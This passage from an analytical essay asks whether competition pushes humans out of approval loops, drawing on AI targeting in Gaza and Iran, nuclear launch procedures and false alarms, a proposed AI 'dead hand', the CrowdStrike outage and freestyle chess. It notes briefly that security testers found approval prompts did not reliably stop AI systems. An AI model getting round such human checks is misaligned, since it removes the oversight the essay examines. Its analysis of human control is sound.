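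Poor human approval also does not by itself make autonomy inevitable. If people approve badly because too many decisions reach them, an army can remove the people or send them fewer decisions. Hill and Gerras assume that officers cannot take longer to decide, but whether that is true depends on what the enemy would do with the extra time.

### The enemy's speed or the wish for more targets?

Most of the targets in Gaza did not force a quick decision the way a missile flying towards a ship does. RUSI notes that Gaza's militants had no real air defences, so Israeli aircraft could watch the territory almost constantly.

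The pressure for speed came largely from the Israeli side. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that about 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, told ministers that his aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they hadn't hit 5,000. Halevi said the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to bomb with everything he had. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews also recalled constant pressure to supply more targets. By November 10, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

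Human approval was a bottleneck, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. The commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 had written in 2021 of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. But Ben Daniel's account suggests that the bottleneck became intolerable because the government wanted more destruction, not because the enemy was faster. Ben Daniel is a severe critic of the war, though the exchange between Netanyahu and Halevi comes from the mainstream newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth.

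A rough calculation shows how much time longer reviews would have taken. Suppose that 100 analysts, each working 10 hours a day, had reviewed all 37,000 people on Lavender's list:

| Review per person | Total work | Time for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | About 6 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 37 days |

The number of analysts is invented, but the army could have spent much longer on each person without waiting years for its list. It also didn't need to finish the list before attacking anyone on it. The army might have had only a short time to strike, for example if a suspect was about to leave a building, but analysts could have checked beforehand whether he was a militant.

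Some operations in Gaza did leave people very little time. During the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, the rescuers' vehicle got stuck and the IDF had only minutes to protect them. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF acknowledges making more mistakes about nearby civilians than it would have if the operation had gone to plan. In cases like this, the enemy's speed does shorten the time for human judgement, which is quite different from working through a list of 37,000 names.

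Iran is harder to classify. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI helps leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", which is the popular version of the OODA loop. Klare reports that officials valued Maven's speed because repeated strikes kept Iran from rebuilding its forces. That could justify haste against a missile launcher that might move within the hour, but a school building doesn't move, and leaving this one off the list until somebody had checked it would have reduced the first day's strikes by about 0.1 percent.

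It is also unclear how much the speed achieved. By July, after well over 13,000 strikes, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still continuing in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the military gave up review time for speed and scale that were less useful than it believed, which can happen without pressure from a rival.

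Rivalry may have contributed indirectly, since the Pentagon adopted its "AI-first" strategy to seek military dominance. But these wars are much stronger evidence that human approval can become nominal than that faster enemies cause this to happen.

The laws of war may help explain why armies keep an approval step that catches few errors. They apply to each attack separately and require the attacker to take precautions before each one. Human Rights Watch argued that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Ben Daniel contends that individual approvals made mass bombing in Gaza look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, a signature is useful to an army even if it took 20 seconds, because it shows that a person accepted responsibility. Removing the person would save little more time and would give up that protection.

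### Errors before AI

People made similar mistakes long before these systems existed. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 after misreading correct data. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. People compiling a target list by hand could also have included the school in Minab if they had used an old map.

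This is a good reason not to blame AI for every bad strike, but AI may still affect the danger. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. Lewis says that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

The number of strikes also matters, because mistakes can increase even as the error rate falls. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and 2% of those strikes, or two a day, hit the wrong people or places. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, there will be ten mistaken strikes a day. The army could truthfully say that its targeting had become twice as accurate, even though it was making five times as many mistakes.

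## Nuclear launch decisions: why humans have been kept

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the strong claim that competition usually ends human approval. If short warning times and a dangerous rival were enough to remove people from a decision, they should have removed them from nuclear launch decisions. An American president might have only minutes to answer an attack that could destroy the country, yet the president still decides. Even the Soviet system that came closest to fully automatic launch seems to have kept people involved.

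### From launch to decision

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how the United States would respond to a missile attack:

1. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon.
2. Warning crews judge how likely it is that the attack is real. If they are confident enough, officers bring in more senior people and then the president, possibly just minutes after the launch.
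3. Ground radars detect long-range missiles about 10 minutes after launch. They provide an independent check, because they track the missile itself and not its heat.
4. The president hears advice and chooses a response, usually from a book of prepared strike options that a military aide keeps nearby. The president can also choose to wait.
5. The Pentagon's command centre confirms the president's identity and sends a coded order, which takes about a minute.
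6. Launch crews check the codes and fire.

A land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes about 15. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of the system, put the limit at 10 minutes.

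These estimates are short because the American missiles also need time to escape the attack. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, described by the National Security Archive (2019), found that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves 23 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide. An attack from a nearby submarine would leave eight minutes.

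### Launch on warning

The time pressure comes mostly from land-based missiles. Bombers can take off and submarines can hide, but the United States keeps these missiles in fixed silos that an enemy can target. *Launch on warning* means firing them after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed but risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

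The Carter administration considered this problem in the late 1970s. According to one internal critique, a president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) revisited the question in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, after Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. They report that successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning while trying not to depend on it. They recommend keeping the option, because an enemy who can't be sure of destroying the silos before the missiles launch has less reason to attack. The United States has therefore kept the ability to launch quickly because of rivalry, but the president must still give the order.

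### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. Software that simulated an attack had somehow entered the live warning system. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern on the screens matched what operators expected from an all-out attack. Ten fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and officers called off the alert.

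The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The 2,200 figure fits June better, because the fault that month filled the screens with twos.

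NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. It had the same format as a report of an attack, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Displays at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. Its duty officer sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

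*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that staff at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Three days later, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews had to start their engines again.

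The bomber crews responded almost automatically because the duty officer had been told to alert them at any sign of attack. Starting an engine is easy to undo, and the system kept slower human judgement for irreversible steps. But the Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the two sources of data before alerting crews.

Hart and Goldwater also counted how often people had to make such judgements. Between January 1979 and June 1980, command posts held 147 conferences, about two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Four of these alarms led to a higher-level conference, and none reached the final level, which includes the president. A machine that handled the same flow of alarms and wrongly launched in one case in 1,000 would have started a nuclear war about once every ten years.

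The senators concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated it", and Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officials might have reacted more dangerously if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. The *Vincennes* case supports his concern, since the ship's crew misread accurate data when they expected an attack. People caught these particular errors, but the alarms came when almost nobody had another reason to expect a nuclear war.

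### What Petrov did

The Soviet Union had its own serious false alarm on September 26, 1983, when relations with the United States were much worse. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a centre near Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was not certain, but he distrusted the new system and doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reaching a satellite's sensor at an unusual angle.

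Some specialists on Soviet forces do not think Petrov's report would have decided whether the Soviet Union launched, though people often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He was several levels below anyone who could order an attack. The alarm went up the chain automatically, and officers above him would have assessed it too. Soviet plans at the time also relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, rather than launching on warning.

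Chatham House gives Petrov's decision more weight. Without it, Soviet commanders might have issued a *preliminary command*, which would have prepared the system to pass on a launch order. This is compatible with the sceptics' account, since a preliminary command would not have launched anything. Petrov probably stopped a dangerous situation from getting worse, but a war would still have required several mistakes by other people.

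### The Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a reply. In the 1980s they built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand", to make retaliation possible anyway. Its details are still secret, but according to the National Security Archive and other accounts it worked roughly like this:

1. The leadership activated the system in a crisis.
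2. The system checked for signs of a nuclear attack, such as explosions, and for a loss of contact with political and military leaders.
3. If it found both, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets.
4. The rockets transmitted launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

On this account, Perimeter was semi-automatic, because people had to activate it and other people had to launch the rockets. It is unclear how much freedom the bunker officers had to refuse. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, their approval might have been a formality, particularly since they would have had no leaders to consult. Blair was uneasy that the system combined so much automation with so few people.

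Perimeter may nonetheless have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to decide quickly. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said that it was meant to restrain leaders who might otherwise launch too soon. A leader who trusted the system to retaliate after his death could wait to find out whether a warning was real. But a fault in the system could have been catastrophic when nobody senior was left to correct it.

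### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand*, apply the argument about slow steps directly to nuclear war. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Warning time has fallen from hours, when the threat came from bombers, to half an hour or less with missiles.
2. New weapons may shorten it further. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles are hard to detect at all.
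3. The president may soon have too little time to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order.
4. The president should therefore consider approving responses in advance. An AI system would detect the attack, select one of those responses and order it.

This resembles the way officers on an Aegis ship write firing rules before a battle, but with far more at stake. It would go further than Perimeter, because the AI would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. Lowther and McGiffin admit that such a system would be hard to build, since it could not learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a game-playing program learns from repeated games. They also discuss alternatives, including forces that could better survive a first strike, and say that their main concern is the shrinking decision time rather than the choice of remedy.

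In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new Russian weapons have changed less than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. Russia's Avangard, which glides towards its target after a rocket launches it, is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long route, so it gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines do threaten Washington, but they have for decades. O'Brien also doubts that an AI could cope with the data in a real crisis, when an enemy would feed false information to sensors and destroy communications. In Go, by contrast, which Lowther and McGiffin mention as an AI success, players always know where the pieces are.

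The AI they propose would also be no help against a missile that nobody detects, because it would depend on the same sensors as the president. Even an instant decision wouldn't save a silo from a missile that arrives in six minutes if American missiles need about seven to get away. The AI could help if the missile killed the president first, but there are less dangerous ways to prepare for that. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, keeping the president's plane in the air for longer, and "letters of last resort", which British prime ministers write to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed.

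### The fear of striking second

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of pressure in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a homeowner and a burglar, both armed, who meet in the house. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

A small calculation shows when fear makes an attack look sensible. Suppose that starting a war costs a country F, being struck first costs it S, and peace costs nothing. If the country thinks an attack is coming with probability p, waiting has an expected cost of p × S. Striking first then looks better when:

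p > F/S

If striking first cuts a country's damage from 100 to 50, the country would attack once it thought an enemy attack was more likely than not. If the enemy could retaliate so heavily that striking first only cut the damage to 95, the country would have to be more than 95% sure. Each country's fear increases the other's, because each knows that the other is making the same calculation and may attack out of suspicion.

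Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Suppose two forces of autonomous weapons face each other at close range in a crisis. Each must react quickly to avoid being destroyed, so a malfunction or misread signal on one side could set off an exchange before people can stop it. Altmann and Sauer compare this to stock market flash crashes. They also warn that autonomous weapons could threaten nuclear forces, for instance by hunting submarines.

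In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz agrees that machine speed could make crises less stable, because a country that expects to lose quickly has a stronger reason to strike first. But he also points out that commanders want weapons they can control, which gives them their own reason to avoid unpredictable ones. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green have argued that countries unsure whether their nuclear forces would survive an attack are the most likely to automate them. No crisis has yet tested these arguments, but the last one fits Perimeter well, which Soviet leaders built because they feared losing the ability to retaliate.

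### Why waiting is affordable

The United States has resisted the pressure to automate largely because a mistaken launch would be ruinous for the United States itself, since Russia would probably respond with hundreds of warheads. A trading firm can lose money on a fifth of its races and still profit overall, but being faster on other occasions can't make up for a mistaken nuclear war.

Waiting to respond is much less dangerous than the race against incoming missiles suggests. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president could delay a response even during the Cold War, because bombers could leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive an attack. Chambers and colleagues also consider submarines on patrol very likely to survive. They expect little pressure to fire quickly if an attack threatened only some silos. The pressure would be high only in a massive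 attack that seemed likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

A president who waits through a real attack may lose the silo-based missiles but can still retaliate from submarines, whereas launching on a false alarm would start the war that the missiles were meant to prevent. The submarines therefore give the president more time to judge whether an attack is real. They can retaliate only if orders reach them, so the United States also keeps command aircraft that can relay a launch order if the main command centres are destroyed.

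This protection could weaken if better sensors and AI made submarines easy to find, because the United States would then have more to lose by waiting. Countries with few or no submarines already have less room to delay.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but it was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. It also covered only the decision itself. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy had gone further, promising to also keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision.

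Talks continued under Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi in September 2026 to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

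Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent's wording also doesn't specify what counts as a major action, or whether the human must approve it or only be "involved".

*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three presidents reaffirmed in writing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments.

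### Deciding on a machine's evidence

A promise to leave the final decision to a person does not ensure that the person can judge the evidence well. The president would learn of a missile attack only through computers and the officers who interpret their output. According to Knight-Boyle, after Carter complained that the war plans were too complicated for a quick decision, officials reduced them to a short list of options that a former military aide compared to a breakfast menu.

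AI could help by finding errors or comparing sources faster than people can. For this reason, O'Brien, who opposes automated launches, supports using it to sort intelligence. It could also make errors harder to notice. In June 1980, staff became suspicious partly because their screens disagreed and the numbers made no sense. If an AI had combined the same faulty data into one consistent report of an attack, with a high confidence score, they would have had fewer reasons to doubt it. A president with six minutes to read that report might be formally in the loop but have little basis for rejecting its conclusion, unless someone could still check the satellites and radars separately.

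## Cyber defence: automatic response and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

People who defend computer networks have let software act alone for years, partly because a technician can reconnect a wrongly disconnected laptop in seconds, whereas nobody can take back a nuclear launch. Faster attacks give defenders reason to automate more. But fast defensive mistakes can also do great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, though it was live for just 78 minutes.

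### From disclosure to attack

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, its maker usually publishes a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw. Customers then have to install the patch before attackers use the flaw against them. The patch also helps attackers, because it points to what was wrong with the old version.

This race has become much faster. In 2018, attackers used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a review of break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers used a flaw an average of seven days before the patch came out.

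A few extreme cases can pull an average like this down sharply. If attackers exploit one flaw 97 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the average is also minus 7 days, even though customers had three days to install nine of the ten patches. Other measures still show a short interval after disclosure, which Microsoft (2026) puts at less than ten days. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that when someone had published code demonstrating the attack, attackers exploited 91% of flaws within 48 hours. The fastest case took 35 minutes.

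CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure leaves out flaws without public demonstration code. Attackers never use most flaws. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports confirmed attacks on 146 serious flaws disclosed in 2025, and puts the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited at 0.8%. Defenders, however, don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

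AI speeds up turning knowledge of a flaw into an attack, and Microsoft reports that the median time is now under 24 hours. AI can also help attackers find flaws before a patch exists. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch existed, from only a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, but this works less well if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

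But AI probably explains little of the fall up to 2025. Kutscher blamed the vast majority of successful break-ins on ordinary human and organisational failures, and did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

Defenders are much slower. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. Human approval may account for only a small part of that, because companies also have to find the affected machines, test the patch and wait for a convenient time to restart them. If approval takes one of the 87 days, removing it shortens the process by about 1%. If attackers strike before a patch exists, faster patching can't prevent the attack, so defenders have to detect and contain it.

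### What software does alone and what waits for a person

Security software blocks malicious files without human approval. Microsoft (2026) counts about 4.7 million blocks of new malicious files a day, or 54 every second. If people reviewed each one for ten seconds, the work would take about 13,000 hours a day, and files would have to wait in a queue.

Many security products can also isolate a machine automatically, cutting it off from the rest of the network so that an intruder can't move on to other computers. Microsoft's automated defences have reduced response times from hours to seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. This speed can matter because some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may lock up the victim's data for ransom. Kutscher reports that the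 median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defender who treats the first alert as routine and doesn't read it immediately may find the second group already at work.

Shutting down a whole business system or patching critical equipment usually still waits for a person, even though the attacker may be just as fast. The difference is in what a false alarm costs. Suppose an alert has probability q of being a real attack, waiting for a person adds damage D if it is real, and acting on a false alarm costs F. If the person would always judge correctly, acting automatically is cheaper when:

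q × D > (1 − q) × F

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of alerts are real and that waiting for a person to review a real one adds $100,000 of damage. Waiting then has an expected cost of $5,000 per alert. If isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, acting at once has an expected cost of $190. If stopping a factory by mistake costs $1 million, the expected cost is $950,000. A company facing these costs might automate laptop isolation but not factory shutdowns.

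Patching a hospital scanner or a power station's control computer is difficult for similar reasons, because the patch may require a restart at a bad time or stop the equipment from working. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects some bureaucratic delays in defence to remain even with very fast AI, because skipping them may carry unacceptable social or legal risks.

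### An update for everyone at once

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House hearing in September 2024 that the company was founded on a military idea, Boyd's OODA loop, and on acting faster than the adversary.

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs on each customer's computer. Before the outage, the company updated the sensor in two ways. One was to release new sensor code, which it tested extensively and then sent to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

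The second kind of update, Rapid Response Content, gave the existing code new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* explains that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, to all customers at once. They were meant to keep up with new threats, and CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code. It checked them automatically but did not release them in stages.

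CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure as follows:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released sensor code that could examine how Windows programs communicate with one another. A definition file listed 21 inputs for this feature, but the code supplied only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch. The test data had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing input.
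3. Four updates in March and April used the feature without trouble, because they had a wildcard there too.
4. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of patterns, one of which needed a real 21st input. The company's automatic checker, the Content Validator, passed them because it also assumed that there would be 21.
5. The sensor tried to read a 21st input and went past the end of the list. No check stopped it. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

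CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and hospitals cancelled surgeries. At the congressional hearing on the outage, the committee's chairman put the losses at $5.4 billion, according to Healthcare IT News' *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill*.

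Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Some kept crashing before they could download the corrected version, so technicians had to delete the bad file by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29.

Having a person approve each update might not have prevented the outage, because the new patterns would have looked wrong only to a reviewer who knew that the sensor supplied just 20 inputs. Running the file on an ordinary Windows computer for a few minutes would probably have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike relied instead on its March test, the Content Validator and the earlier successes. A simple check before trading could likewise have prevented the failure at Knight Capital.

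CrowdStrike also had little reason to rush this update. It was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it was trying to stop a known attack. The company had built a fast channel for emergencies and used it for routine updates as well.

### Putting the delay back

After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release these updates in stages. It tests each new set of patterns, then sends it to successively larger groups of computers. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on how the computers are running, and it can withdraw the update if something goes wrong.

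If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, followed by a two-hour wait, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Everyone else would have gone two more hours without the new patterns. That delay is modest compared with the 48 hours in CrowdStrike's own research on attackers, but it would be too long for a flaw like the one attackers exploited in 35 minutes.

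Customers can now also choose to get updates as soon as CrowdStrike offers them, wait for general release, or postpone or refuse them. Meyers told Congress that customers who wait risk having out-of-date protection. People at each company can therefore decide in advance how much speed to trade for safety, and a hospital might choose differently for its office laptops and the computers in its operating theatres.

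CrowdStrike did not have to send fewer updates because of the staged releases. It was still releasing 10 to 12 a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). Each update takes longer to arrive, but the daily total doesn't have to fall because one update can start its tests while another is reaching its last group of customers.

CrowdStrike's decision to slow its updates after the July 2024 outage is evidence against the strong claim that competition usually prevails over anything that slows a process down. The attackers it defends against were no slower than before, and a rival could have advertised faster updates. But the outage had shown customers how much harm a mistake could do them, and Congress was asking questions. The case is weaker evidence about human approval, because CrowdStrike mostly restored testing and waiting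 time, and software can do much of the monitoring.

Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that another security firm, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then started releasing updates gradually. CrowdStrike nevertheless built an update channel without gradual release.

After the CrowdStrike outage, a rapid change also caused an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, on December 5, 2025, as it tried to shield customers from a newly disclosed flaw. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers released the main change gradually but then switched off an internal testing tool through a faster system, which sent that second change to the whole network within seconds. For 25 minutes, it caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. A similar failure had happened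 less than three weeks earlier, and Cloudflare had not finished adding safeguards. Turning off the tool wasn't urgent, so the need for speed better explains why the fast system existed than why engineers used it that day.

### Fast actions and slow decisions

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, separates the tactical steps of a cyber attack from operational and strategic decisions. Scanning a network or inspecting a file is tactical and may take a fraction of a second, which is why cyber attacks can seem to leave no time for people. Planning a campaign against a criminal group is operational, and deciding whether to retaliate against another country is strategic. These last two kinds of decision take much longer because people have to weigh complicated risks and get agreement from others.

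Lohn expects AI to add little speed to steps that are already nearly instant, since a large neural network is slow by computer standards and no signal can travel faster than light. AI should help much more with slow technical work, such as finding flaws and writing patches. At the higher levels, handing decisions to AI would remove some of the delay but perhaps not all. The people affected often want different things and haven't said what they want, so even a very capable AI would have to find out.

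The 22-second hand-off in Kutscher's figures is tactical, but intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. Defenders couldn't use that time to deliberate because they didn't know the intruder was there. These delays suggest that many organisations would gain more from detecting attacks sooner than from approving responses faster.

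Lohn also suggests that an organisation may hand operational or strategic decisions to AI because it fears that an adversary will gain an advantage by doing so first. Lohn thinks this fear may speed up delegation more than advances in AI capabilities do. This explanation requires only a belief that rivals will be faster, whereas Branwen's argument requires that they actually are. Two countries could therefore push each other into delegating decisions that neither country's AI handles well. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they rest on reasoning about incentives rather than observed cases.

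A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that if an adversary's AI can attack within minutes, human review may be "the step that ensures we lose." Like Branwen, it treats the human decision as the slow step. Its main example is AI that finds a flaw, writes a patch and then waits for someone to review it.

The essay also suggests that such reviewers may add little protection. Repeating the AI's work loses most of the time it saved. Reviewers who don't repeat it may be approving something they can't judge, which leaves the organisation with the delay of human review but not its protection. The essay proposes slowing or narrowing the system until people can review it properly, or else admitting that it acts alone and designing safeguards for that.

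The essay describes nominal approval well but offers little evidence that it is already common in cyber defence. Its examples are Israel's Lavender program and a Microsoft arrangement in which American "escorts" entered changes to government systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. The second case involved neither AI nor a race against attackers. The claim gets some support from Microsoft's security testers, who found that approval prompts did not reliably stop AI systems.

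The essay also goes beyond the evidence on how autonomous attackers are. Microsoft reports that real attacks run largely by AI began to appear in July 2026 but remain few, and that people still direct most complex break-ins. Defenders have good reason to prepare for faster attacks, but acting as if every attacker already works at machine speed would be an example of the fear Lohn describes.

The essay also does not call for removing people everywhere. It accepts that reviewers sometimes catch real errors, and it distinguishes reversible, contained actions from others. An AI that patches one isolated computer could reasonably work without human review. CrowdStrike's update would have been a poor candidate for this, because the company had sent the file to everyone, and withdrawing it after 78 minutes did not undo the crashes.

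## Computer-assisted chess: when the human partner stopped adding value

In correspondence chess, players exchange moves over months or years, and the main international federation lets them use computers to choose moves. In the world championship final that began in 2020, each player had 50 days for every ten moves. A player can spend a whole evening on one move without falling behind, so if people stop being useful there, slowness can't be the reason.

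Chess therefore helps to distinguish two ways competition can push a person out of a decision. One is *removal for speed*, where the person's judgement is still useful but takes too long. The other is *removal for quality*, where the decisions are better without the person, however much time there is.

### From Kasparov's experiment to a win for two amateurs

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or *engine*, before choosing a move. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in the first event, in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game.

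*Freestyle* tournaments later dropped most of the restrictions and let people, engines or teams of both enter. Eight of these tournaments, with cash prizes, took place between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first. They had ratings of 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess, usually have ratings above 2500. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the pair used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters.

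Machines playing alone did worse than those with human help. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was eliminated early. Another engine playing alone got further, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

The economist Tyler Cowen described what the people in such teams did in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013). They could:

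- steer an engine away from unpromising moves;
- notice where several engines disagreed and have them examine those positions more deeply;
- decide which moves deserved more of the available time;
- prepare traps for an opponent whose engine played predictable openings.

Comparing engines takes more skill with software than with chess, which may help explain how two modest players with three computers could beat grandmasters.

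### When did people stop helping?

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates the change to about 2007. The essay claims that from then on, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Engines playing alone were catching up. They took four of the eight places in the final of the second tournament, in 2006. For the next tournament, the organisers lengthened the games to 60 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move to give the human partners more time to analyse. Even so, about half of the 112 participants in a qualifying tournament in June 2007 let their engines play automatically. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that an engine running alone on 32 processors came first and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines without human help. None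 of the grandmasters qualified.

Automatic play also caused technical problems, and the organisers considered requiring participants to enter every move by hand, which would have put a person back in the loop without giving them any decisions to make.

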